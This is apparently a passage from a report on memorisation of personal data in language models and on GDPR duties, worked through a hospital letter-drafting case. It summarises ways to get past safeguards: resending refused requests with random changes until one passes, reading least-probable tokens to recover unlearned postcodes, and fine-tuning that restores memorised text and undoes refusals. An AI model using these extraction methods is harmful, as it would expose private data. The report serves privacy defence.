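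Training VaultGemma took 2,048 specialised chips and 100,000 steps, each using a batch of about 518,000 sequences. The batches were large because the noise does less damage when more examples share it. The model answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. In a Google blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged the model as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

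The guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. The protection weakens quickly with repetition, because changing k sequences can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^(kε). VaultGemma's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, although the number of copies was below three for most sources. At ε = 2, the multiplier for seven copies is about 1.2 million. A hospital patient may have a dozen letters, so a vendor would have to define the protected record as everything about one patient. Sinha and McKenna recommend this kind of unit wherever each piece of data clearly belongs to one user.

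Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, asked it to write articles from their titles, and had software check each claim against the real article. On AI topics, which the model could not have met in its earlier training, the results were:

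| Model | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% |

The differences are small, and the one between the last two rows may be noise, but human checkers found the same pattern. Among the better articles, they judged 51% of the claims correct without differential privacy and 43% with ε = 16. The private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and at stricter privacy settings they failed to learn it even at the highest frequencies tested.

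This is a difficult trade-off for a hospital, because an invented diagnosis can hurt a patient more than a leaked one. The loss may be smaller for discharge letters than for Wikipedia articles, since the facts in a letter should come from the record in the prompt and the fine-tuning mainly teaches form. The results here don't establish that, so a vendor would have to test it.

Only the developer can train the base model privately. A vendor can fine-tune it privately if it has the model's weights or uses a host that offers private fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma, as a tool for this. The *VaultGemma* report warns that private fine-tuning alone protects the notes used for fine-tuning but leaves the developer's web data as exposed as before, so calling such a model "private" can mislead the buyer.

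### Teaching the model to refuse

After the main training, developers train a model to behave as an assistant, partly on examples of requests it should refuse, such as one for a private person's home address. This training doesn't require a list of the people to protect, and it can work on requests that nobody foresaw. It makes refusals more likely, but the memorised text stays in the model's parameters.

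Refusal rates vary widely between models. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three open-weight chat models for the email addresses of named employees of Enron, a US company whose internal email became public during a federal investigation. Qwen3-8B refused 86% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, refused 9% of the time.

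Repeated attempts can also get past refusals. Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models with a program that resent a refused request with random changes to the spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. This took 258 versions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, which then refused to continue after the first chapter of the book. Those refusals concerned copyright, but developers train models to refuse requests for personal data in the same way.

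*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can retain personal information they have been trained to withhold. The researchers fine-tuned models on the details of 400 invented people, then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of those details. For years of birth, the error score rose to 0.82, where 0 means perfect recall. When the researchers restricted the model to digits that could form a plausible year, the score fell to 0.03.

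Refusal training is almost irrelevant in the hospital case because the doctor made a proper request for a discharge letter, which the model had no reason to refuse.

### Unlearning

If a model has memorised a patient's details, the sure remedy is to delete them from the training data and train the model again. For a large base model, this is too expensive to do for one person. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the trained model. Many run training in reverse on the unwanted text to make the model less likely to produce it, and train further on other data to preserve the model's general ability.

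Hu's team tested whether unlearning removes the data. After unlearning with one common method, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then restricted its output to letters and digits and took the *least* probable character at each step, which recovered about 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. The method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so anyone who knew this could recover them. The same technique did no better than chance on a model that had never seen the data.

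The postcode test was small, with twenty questions about five people, and it requires the model's token probabilities, which users of a hosted service often cannot see. One unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, did better, although a wider search still got closer to the true postcodes than random guessing. But the conditions favoured unlearning, because the researchers knew exactly which entries to remove.

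The Hubble models, which took in personal data during the main training, were harder to clean. Wei's team tried three methods on the 8-billion-parameter model. All three weakened the targeted biographies but also damaged similar ones that the model was supposed to keep. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that a commercial service would receive deletion requests one after another, so any damage might accumulate.

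The survey reports that compressing an unlearned model, by storing its parameters less precisely to save memory, can bring back the forgotten material. But with the method presented in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the model still answered none of the forgotten questions correctly after compression to 4 bits per parameter. The paper's main tests assume that the attacker does not have the deleted data. Hu's team also found that compression alone recovered little personal information. One method's failure therefore does not show that the others fail, but whoever claims that the data are gone should have to prove it.

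Showing that the chatbot no longer gives out the number does not meet that burden. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. The natural use is to compare the treated model with one trained without the data, but for a very large model the second one usually doesn't exist.

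The vendor is in a far better position than the developer because it can delete the letter from its notes, go back to the untouched base model and repeat the fine-tuning. Hu's team used this procedure to set the standard for judging the unlearning methods. Repeating a fine-tuning run on a few thousand letters costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a base model, so a vendor that keeps its notes and the original base model has little reason to rely on approximate unlearning for its own data.

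### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's text before the user sees it and blocks or edits parts of it. The simplest kind looks for any run of, say, 50 tokens that also appears in a list of protected passages. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the lower copying scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to output filters of some kind.

Personal details are usually too short for such a filter, just as they are for the 50-token test. The filter would miss the advertisement "Boat for sale, call Piet Aalders on 020 7946 0112". If the operator shortens the run to five words, the filter catches exact copies of the advertisement, but the model may write "You can reach P. Aalders at +44 20 7946 0112". The two sentences share no run of five words, but both reveal the phone number. Shortening the run further makes the filter block ordinary phrases.

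An operator can instead list the phone number itself, in a standard form without spaces or country code. The filter then catches the number even if the model rewords the sentence around it, but people who want their details kept private must give them to the company that runs the filter, which ends up with a list of people who especially wanted privacy. Storing only a hash of each number helps little, because there are at most ten billion possible UK numbers and a computer can try them all. The filter can also reveal which numbers are listed, since someone can ask a chatbot to repeat a series of numbers and notice which one it withholds.

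A party can filter for a passage only if it has the passage. The developer can block text from its web corpus if it keeps a searchable index of the corpus, and the vendor can do the same for its notes. A hospital that bought the product has neither collection, so it can block a stranger's details only after someone tells it what they are.

A hospital can, however, check a draft discharge letter without a copy of the leaked passage, because it knows which patient the letter is about. Software can compare every name, date of birth and record number in the draft with the patient's own file and flag anything that does not match. This would catch a stranger's name whether it came from the developer's corpus, the vendor's notes or a file the assistant had opened by mistake. It would also flag relatives and referring doctors, so someone has to review the warnings, and it would miss a stranger's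 diagnosis given without a name. It is still probably the most useful single filter for discharge letters, and the deployer is best placed to run it.

### Limits on access and queries

Whoever hosts a model can limit how many requests each customer sends, watch for suspicious patterns and withhold token probabilities. Request limits slow extraction. At a hundred requests a day, the 5,179 attempts it took to get past GPT-4.1's refusal would require about 52 days, unless the attacker opened more accounts. Withholding probabilities blocks the method Hu's team used to read forgotten postcodes, but it also prevents an honest hospital from measuring how likely the model is to produce a particular name.

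Query limits do not prevent accidental leaks. Ten thousand doctors who each send one ordinary request never reach a limit, but they will produce as many chance leaks as one person who sends ten thousand such requests. A deployer can reduce the opportunities for these leaks by giving staff a button that drafts a letter from a fixed template instead of an open text box.

A host can also repair or replace a model quickly, but does not always do so. Ahmed's team notified four companies of its findings in September 2025, and 90 days later the extraction procedure still worked on some of the systems.

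### What fine-tuning adds and what it brings back

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that the memorisation added by a vendor's fine-tuning also occurs with larger datasets and models. In its experiments, the models' test accuracy stayed steady while a finer measure, how well they predicted unseen text, rapidly got worse. A vendor that tracks only accuracy may therefore keep training long after useful learning has stopped.

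The risk also depends on the fine-tuning technique. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that the risk is highest when retraining only a model's final layer and lower with methods that adjust a small number of parameters. It also reports that text memorised during fine-tuning mostly survives later training on human feedback, so a vendor should not expect a final round of safety training to remove it.

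Fine-tuning can also bring back memorized text that the developer had suppressed, as it did with newspaper articles in ChatGPT. Liu's team fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, using only novels by Haruki Murakami, and then gave them summaries of books by other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest run copied by any of the three models exceeded 460 words. The team also found that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B copied a great deal and the version trained as an assistant almost nothing, but fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami restored most of the copying.

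Cooper rejects this paper's headline coverage figures, and one of the paper's own control experiments supports the criticism. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer-written stories should have released very little memorized text, but it still gave a coverage score of 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, although the longest copied run was 18 words. Long runs are better evidence than coverage, and the results for the other two models are more worrying, because they produced runs of 64 and 90 words after fine-tuning on the same stories. Cooper also estimates that the experiments on GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000, which would deter most people from copying books this way. But a vendor that fine-tunes for its own business reasons may make the model more likely to reproduce memorized text at no extra cost.

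The work on Enron's email shows the same for personal data. Zhang and Mireshghallah further trained their three chat models on 1,052 general-knowledge questions that contained no email addresses. They then asked the models for the addresses of 200 employees, excluding any address one could guess from the person's name.

| Model | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
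|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 13% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 9% | 9% |

The models were recalling addresses rather than inventing them, since they never produced any of the 100 made-up addresses the researchers used as a control. General knowledge and reasoning scores stayed about the same, so the checks a company normally runs before a release would have shown nothing wrong. The evidence comes from one well-known public collection of email, and results may differ for other kinds of personal data.

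A vendor whose fine-tuning causes this kind of leak cannot test for it without the developer's training data. When the vendor fine-tunes through the developer's hosted service, the developer holds both the training data and the fine-tuned model, so only the developer can check whether the model leaks that data. A sensible division of duties would have the developer do this before the model goes into use.

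### What changes with open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall or repair the copies. It also cannot see the requests people send to those copies, so it cannot detect extraction attempts or limit the number of queries. Anyone running the model can leave out the output filter, and a little fine-tuning can undo the model's refusals. The attack on forgotten postcodes also becomes practical, because anyone with the weights can read all the model's output probabilities.

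Only measures taken before a model's release keep their full effect afterward, and of these only differential privacy comes with a proof. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states that if a procedure is differentially private, anything computed from its result is private to the same degree. Anyone can therefore fine-tune VaultGemma, compress it or study its parameters without weakening the guarantee for the original training sequences. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that private training defends against someone who has the parameters, while a hosted model exposes only its outputs. The substantial drawbacks of private training are thus easiest to justify for models that a developer intends to give away.

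The vendor and the hospital gain some of the powers that the developer loses. They can keep the model at a fixed version, run their own filters and logs, and apply private fine-tuning without asking a host, but they rarely get access to the web corpus. A hospital running such a model on its own machines can therefore switch it off within minutes of a leak but may be unable to find out what else the model has memorised.

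The table below assumes that the developer hosts the model, the vendor fine-tunes it through the developer's service, and the hospital is the deployer. The last column shows what changes if the vendor downloads open weights instead.

| Measure | Developer | Vendor | Deployer | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete personal data and duplicates from the web corpus | Alone | Cannot | Cannot | No change |
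| Delete personal data and duplicates from the fine-tuning notes | With help | Alone | Alone, for notes it supplies | Developer cannot |
| Train the base model with differential privacy | Alone | Cannot | Cannot | Guarantee survives release |
| Fine-tune with differential privacy | With help | With help | With help | Vendor can do it alone |
| Train the model to refuse | Alone | Alone, through fine-tuning | With help | Anyone with the weights can undo it |
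| Unlearn a passage from the web corpus | Alone, with doubtful results | With help | With help | Copies already downloaded keep the passage |
| Remove a letter by repeating the fine-tuning | With help | Alone | With help | Developer cannot |
| Filter outputs for passages from the web corpus | Alone | With help | With help | Developer can only supply the list |
| Filter outputs for passages from the notes | With help | Alone | With help | Developer cannot |
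| Flag names and numbers that are not in the patient's file | With help | With help | Alone | Developer cannot |
| Limit and log queries | Alone | Alone, within its product | Alone, for its own staff | Developer cannot |
| Repair or withdraw the model | Alone | Alone, for its product | Can only stop using it | Developer cannot |

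## Assigning duties under the GDPR

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller may owe a duty that only another company in the supply chain can carry out. A supervisory authority, a national regulator that enforces the GDPR, investigating the hospital's draft letter would probably first ask whether the model itself contains personal data. It would then work out who controlled each activity and what that controller should have done.

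### Whether a model contains personal data

When a hospital uses a model to turn clinical notes into a discharge letter, the notes and the letter are clearly personal data. The model itself is a file of numbers in which no one can point to a patient. If that file nevertheless contains personal data, a hospital that downloads it is storing information about strangers, needs a legal basis for doing so, and may have to answer requests from them. Otherwise, the GDPR covers only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out.

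The Irish supervisory authority asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether models trained on personal data are anonymous, because the national authorities had no common position. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB answered that they are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each claim of anonymity separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, including by statistical methods, is "insignificant". The likelihood that a user would obtain such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use.

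The EDPB attached no percentage to "insignificant", and whether a likelihood qualifies can depend on whether one counts a single user's outputs or everyone's. If an assistant writes a certain patient's name in one draft in a million, a hospital that drafts 10,000 letters a year has about a 1% chance of seeing the name that year. Across a thousand such hospitals, the name would appear about ten times a year on average, and the chance that it never appears in a year is less than one in 10,000. The total across all users seems the better measure, since the test covers what anyone is reasonably likely to do with the model.

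A controller that claims its model is anonymous has to document that claim. The EDPB's list of possible evidence includes steps to limit the personal data collected, make people in the data harder to identify, prevent extraction and test resistance to attacks. The French authority, CNIL, took the same approach in its 2025 guidance and recommends that developers try extraction attacks on their own models. Testing only the finished chatbot would be weak evidence, because chat training hides much of what a model has memorised.

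The Hamburg data protection authority had reached the opposite conclusion in a July 2024 discussion paper, five months before the EDPB. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, none of which relates to an identifiable person. It added that an output matching the training text might be a coincidence, and that extraction attacks may take disproportionate effort. The authority concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can demand access or erasure only for inputs and outputs. In its view, developers must still train lawfully, but unlawful training does not make a deployer's later use of the model unlawful.

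The argument about fragments fails because a hospital database also stores a patient's name as numbers, and what matters is whether someone can recover the name. Coincidence cannot explain a model reproducing a random code exactly. The argument about effort is the strongest of the three, because extracting one particular patient's letter may be very hard. But it fails the second half of the EDPB's test, since a doctor can come across a stranger's diagnosis by accident, without trying to extract it.

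The EDPB's view is likely to prevail among regulators, though courts can disagree with it. If an authority does not follow one of its opinions, another authority or the Commission can take the matter to the EDPB for a binding decision.

In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether pseudonymised data are personal data can depend on who holds them, because a recipient may have no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. This is called pseudonymisation, and whoever holds the key can reverse it.

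The ruling hardly helps a vendor whose model outputs a full name, since any reader can identify the person from it. It matters more for a vendor that trains on coded clinical notes without the key. Such a vendor might argue that neither the notes nor the model contains personal data in its hands. However, paragraph 85 of the judgment treats pseudonymised data as personal for the purposes of a transfer if the new recipient may be able to identify people. The vendor's argument would therefore fail once it delivered the model to the hospital that supplied the notes, where staff might recognise a patient from a rare illness and an admission date.

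In November 2025, the European Commission tried to write this ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit that drafts law reform proposals, supported the idea but not the wording. *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True* (Wendehorst and colleagues, 2026), written for the ELI, objected that under the Commission's text information would not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify someone, which contradicts paragraph 85. The ELI paper's own draft would keep a recipient without the key responsible for the security of the coded data and for what happens when it passes the data on.

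The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, also opposed the new definition. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents the member states, kept the old definition in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new Article 25a that the Council would add instead. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, but would count again once that party passed them to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf could never use this exemption, so a vendor that fine-tunes a model on a hospital's instructions would stay fully within the GDPR even if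 the hospital kept the re-identification key.

### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Two or more organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and according to its instructions. The ICO applied these roles to generative AI in its consultation on the supply chain, which sets out provisional views under the UK GDPR. In its analysis, an organisation can have different roles for different activities, and each role depends on its actual influence over that activity, even if a contract calls it a processor.

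The developer is the controller when it collects web data and trains the base model, because it chooses the types and sources of data. Customers who cannot see the data do not control this choice. The developer may hire a firm to collect pages or buy a ready-made collection. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, the roles in such arrangements depend on the facts of each case. The same draft suggests excluding websites that by their nature contain certain types of data and filtering what remains. Leaving out patient forums and medical fundraising sites would prevent many leaks like variant A, where the patient's details came from the public web.

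Responsibility for fine-tuning is less clear. The ICO gives the example of a company that sends its customers' data to a developer, which uses the data to fine-tune its own model for the company. If the company has meaningful influence over the main decisions, it is the controller and the developer is its processor. If it has little influence, the two are joint controllers, because their purposes and means are inseparable. CNIL also treats a company that builds an AI system for a client as a possible processor. In one of its examples, CNIL regards hospitals as joint controllers when they together choose how to train a medical imaging system, with each hospital's data staying on its own premises.

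In the running case, the vendor fine-tuned the model to make a product it could sell. It chose that purpose, so it is the controller for the clinical notes, even if it first received them as a hospital's processor. Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats a processor that starts deciding purposes as a controller. The ICO concludes that a processor cannot train its own later models on a customer's data unless the customer agrees to transfer the data to it as a separate controller.

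When a doctor asks the assistant for a draft, the hospital is a controller because it decided to use the assistant. The companies behind the assistant might be joint controllers, processors or mere suppliers of a product. For hosted models, the ICO leans towards joint control. The developer's earlier decisions largely determine what happens in use, and the deployer often cannot inspect or change them. The ICO thinks many companies that have described themselves as controller and processor would be better described as joint controllers.

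Joint control has limits, however. In the *Fashion ID* case of 2019, a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The EU Court of Justice held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. By the same reasoning, a hospital that buys an assistant does not become a joint controller of the developer's earlier web scraping. The ICO's analysis, with that limit, gives roughly these roles in the hospital case:

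| Activity | Developer | Vendor | Hospital using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting web data and training the base model | Controller | No role | No role |
| Fine-tuning on clinical notes for the vendor's own product | Processor or joint controller if it hosts the work, otherwise no role | Controller | No role, unless it supplied notes |
| Fine-tuning for one hospital on its instructions | Processor or joint controller if it hosts the work, otherwise no role | Processor, or joint controller if the hospital has little influence | Controller |
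| Drafting letters with a hosted model | Processor or joint controller | Processor or joint controller | Controller |
| Drafting letters with an open-weight model on the hospital's machines | Usually no role | Processor if it runs or maintains the system | Controller |

A hospital that supplies notes for the vendor's own product is also a controller, because it decided to share them, and it needs a lawful basis for sharing them. A developer that publishes weights containing personal data is a controller for the publication, even though it plays no part in the later drafting.

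If the hospital and the vendor are joint controllers, they must agree who does what, but under Article 26 the patient can exercise their rights against either one, even if their contract assigns the task to the other. If they are separate controllers, the patient has to find the right one, and the sentence in the draft does not show which one that is.

### Checking that a model was lawfully trained

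If the developer had no right to use the fundraising page about the patient's illness, the hospital's use of the model may also be unlawful. Under the EDPB's Opinion, that depends on what the model still contains and who is using it.

If the company that trained the model also deploys it, as with a developer's own chatbot, the authority decides case by case how far the original fault affects the later use. If the developer has genuinely anonymised the model before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original fault should not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data, such as a patient record in the prompt.

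In the EDPB's remaining scenario, which is closest to the hospital's position, the model still contains personal data and a different controller deploys it. Authorities should then consider whether the deployer made an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer had processed the data unlawfully. The assessment should cover the source of the data and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it should be more detailed when the deployment poses greater risks. This duty arises from the accountability principle, under which a controller must be able to show that its own processing is lawful.

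For discharge letters, a superficial check would be hard to defend. A hospital could reasonably ask the developer what kinds of websites it collected, how it tried to keep out health data, and what the results of memorisation tests on the base model were. It could ask the vendor whose notes it used, on what legal ground, and how it measured the names left after cleaning. It could also search for decisions against either company. A large hospital has, or can hire, the technical expertise to do this.

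The hospital can't verify most of the answers because it can't search either company's data. A clean record is also weak evidence, since authorities have not examined the training data of most models. The assessment therefore tests the hospital's care much more than the developer's. If a developer refuses to answer, the ICO advises either asking for the information or recognising that the developer controls that part of the processing and recording it as a controller or joint controller. That may clarify who is responsible for what, but for health records, choosing another model would be safer.

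The dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB has its largest practical effect on deployers here. If Hamburg is right, the hospital does not need to investigate how the developer trained the model, because the model contains no personal data and unlawful training would not make the hospital's use unlawful. Under the EDPB's Opinion, the hospital needs either good evidence that the model is anonymous or a documented assessment of how the developer trained it.

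### Which duties a deployer can meet alone

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their processing, both when they choose the means and while they carry it out. It does not bind a company that only supplies a product, though Recital 78, an explanatory passage at the start of the GDPR, encourages producers to design products that let their customers comply. The hospital is therefore responsible for data protection in the design of a letter-drafting system that another company built. It can meet this duty mostly through its choice of product, for example by buying an assistant that compares the names in each draft with the patient's file. The developer has its own Article 25 duty for the training, under which it should be required to filter and deduplicate the web data.

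Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to keep personal data secure and, where appropriate, to test their security regularly. A hospital can restrict access and keep logs on its own, but its test letters cannot rule out rare leaks, so it needs test results from a company that has the model's weights and training data.

Article 28 requires a processor to help the controller with security and to provide the information needed to show compliance. A developer that has only supplied a product owes no such help under the GDPR. A hospital may therefore be able to demand the developer's test results if the model runs on the developer's servers, but have no right to them if it downloaded the weights.

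Under Article 33, a controller must notify its supervisory authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to accidental disclosure of personal data. A leak from a model working as built probably counts, because Article 32 includes confidentiality among the aims of security, though a company might argue that no security was breached.

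The risk depends on who has seen the sentence. If the doctor spotted the stranger's name and deleted it, only a professional bound by secrecy has seen it, and the hospital might reasonably conclude that it need not notify anyone. If the letter went home with another patient, that patient now knows a stranger's diagnosis.

Article 33's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator gives the hospital enough time to search the prompt and find out whether the assistant fetched the wrong file. It may not be enough time to get a vendor to search its notes, and is almost certainly too short for a search of the developer's web corpus. Article 33 allows a controller to supply information in stages, so the hospital can notify the regulator before it knows the cause. The hospital also has to work out whom to tell under Article 34, but a name and an illness may fit several people. A vendor that kept its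 original notes could identify the right person. Where individual messages would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR permits a public announcement, which here would have to leave out the name.

Another gap is that the GDPR does not require a hospital to report a breach to a separate controller further up the chain, although a processor must tell its controller without undue delay. Only the vendor or developer can find out whether the same name is appearing in other hospitals' drafts. Unless the contract requires hospitals to report these leaks, each one may delete the sentence from its own draft and take no further action.

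The Council's position would probably make this worse. According to Cornelißen, controllers would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do it. A draft that a doctor corrected would rarely meet that threshold. An authority that received such reports from forty hospitals could have recognized that the model was defective, even though each incident was minor.

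Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances. If the stranger in the draft asks the hospital, it can delete the draft and the related logs, apart from copies it needs for legal claims. It cannot remove the passage from the model, so its only other options are to filter the name or stop using the assistant. Of the companies behind the assistant, only the vendor has an affordable way to erase the data, and only for its own notes.

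Article 19 requires a developer that erases personal data to inform each recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the developer has published the model's weights, it may not know who the recipients are.

### The pending amendments to the GDPR

Two parts of the Digital Omnibus deal directly with AI models. One is the Commission's proposed Article 88c, which would state that companies may rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data when developing and operating AI, where appropriate and unless the person's interests override theirs. This existing legal basis does not require consent, but the interest must be genuine and lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and the company's interest must be balanced against the person's rights.

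Article 88c would not cover special category data, such as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. For these, the Commission proposed a new exception with conditions in Article 9(5). A controller would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it still found in its datasets or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would instead have to stop the data from being "used to produce outputs" and from reaching third parties.

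Wendehorst and colleagues supported both proposals in principle but identified several drafting problems. Article 88c would require companies "to protect against non-disclosure" of data retained in a model, presumably the reverse of what the Commission meant. Read literally, the phrase might forbid output filters. They also doubted that the article would solve the real difficulty, which is that a developer cannot balance interests separately for every item in a corpus of billions of pages. The EDPB had already accepted that developing AI can be a legitimate interest.

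The Council's position changed during 2026. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that the member states opposed Article 88c altogether, although the EDPB and the EDPS had accepted it on condition that it included safeguards. Six months later the Council agreed to a version of it, now numbered Article 88bis. Cornelißen reports that the balancing test remains and that safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training data may contain special category data only as a residue that the company did not set out to collect. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is not technically possible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

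The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, strongly objects to the text. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it happened "in the context of AI", including the use of decades-old messages and the data of people who were never customers. It considers the new safeguards empty because the duties in Articles 21 and 24 already apply to all processing.

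noyb is right about the safeguards, which mainly repeat existing law. Its claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful goes too far if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen reports. Still, a company could expect a friendlier hearing for an interest that the GDPR names expressly, and the individual would have to object after the event. For memorised data, an objection made after training comes too late to be of much use.

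The duty to keep residual health data out of outputs would be the first GDPR rule written with memorisation in mind. However, the Commission's version applies when a controller "identifies" special category data, so a developer that never searches its corpus for such data might never trigger the duty to remove it. It would also be difficult to publish a model's weights after finding information about a patient's illness in them, since publication makes the data available to third parties.

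The condition for filtering instead of deleting matters even more. Retraining a large model to remove one patient's data is technically possible, but most companies would call the effort disproportionate. Under the Commission's wording, the developer could therefore filter. If the Council's final wording allows filtering only when deletion is technically impossible, as Cornelißen's summary suggests, the developer might have to retrain.

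None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October.

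### The ELI's proposal for outputs

Neither institution's text settles who is the controller of an output. Wendehorst and colleagues propose an Article 88d to settle this. Under it, an output would be personal data whenever someone could reasonably relate it to an identifiable person, even if that person's data were not in the training set. Their example is an output that names a journalist, Peter Smith, as a convicted child abuser. Whether this concerns a real Peter Smith depends on factors such as his profession, how many journalists share his name and what else is known about him. The rule would cover fabricated statements as well as leaked data, so patients would not have to prove how a model came to produce a sentence about them.

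Whoever decides to generate, use or store the output would be a controller of the personal data in it. The provider, which in their draft includes vendors further down the chain, would also be a controller if the model systematically produced such output and the information did not come from a downstream source beyond the provider's control, such as a user's leading prompt or a web search. In the hospital case, a file that the assistant fetched from the hospital's live records would also be such a source, so a leak of that kind would normally remain the hospital's responsibility.

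The rule's weak point is the word "systematic", explained as more than a unique occasion. Suppose an assistant writes one patient's name in one draft in 10,000, and 50 hospitals each draft 10,000 letters a year. Each hospital would see the name about once a year and could accurately report a unique occasion, even though the provider's product leaked it about 50 times across all the hospitals. The rule would work better if the provider had to show that an output was not systematic, since it can calculate the probability of the name appearing and collect reports from all its customers.

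The draft also avoids the dispute over whether a model's parameters contain personal data. If a model can systematically generate data about a person, the party that controls the model would have the same obligations as if it stored that data.

Their alternative Article 88c is easier on developers. The law would judge the training and use of a model as a whole, without a separate balancing test for each item of data. If removing someone's data took disproportionate effort, the controller would have to install safeguards such as filters without undue delay, and delete the data once it could do so with proportionate effort, for instance at the next major revision. That is a sensible compromise for a hosted model, which its developer replaces regularly, but it does little for people whose data is in a copy that a hospital downloaded two years ago and never updates. The hospital would also lose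 the benefit of the article if the system did not meet the required standard, so its legal position would still depend on work it cannot check.

### Variants A and B

In variant A, the developer is the controller for collecting the fundraising page. The exception for health data that the person has "manifestly made public" does not fit, because a relative wrote the page. The developer would need another ground, and the patient should send any erasure request to the developer. The hospital is the controller for the draft, and must deal with the breach and show that it assessed the model before using it. If it did so properly, the GDPR gives an authority little reason to blame the hospital for the page in the corpus.

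The amendments would change the developer's position more than the hospital's. The page would probably count as residual health data, so the developer would have to delete it from the corpus and either remove it from the model or block it from outputs. If the vendor downloaded the weights, the vendor or the hospital would have to run the output filter. The GDPR contains no specific duty to filter out a stranger's details that someone else collected, although Articles 25 and 32 provide some support for one.

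In variant B, where the name came from the vendor's clinical notes, the proposed exception for residual data would not help the vendor because it collected patient records on purpose. The vendor needs another ground for using health data or must anonymise the notes first. If a name from the notes appears in a draft, anonymisation has failed for at least that patient, and the vendor's model would no longer pass the EDPB's test. The vendor would have to report the breach, identify the patient and repeat the fine-tuning without the letter.

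The hospital that supplied the notes is responsible for its decision to share them. If the vendor was its processor, the hospital also had to choose one that offered sufficient guarantees of data protection. If a different hospital uses the assistant, it never held the file of the patient whose data leaked. It is still the controller of the draft, but the vendor is responsible for most of the repair.

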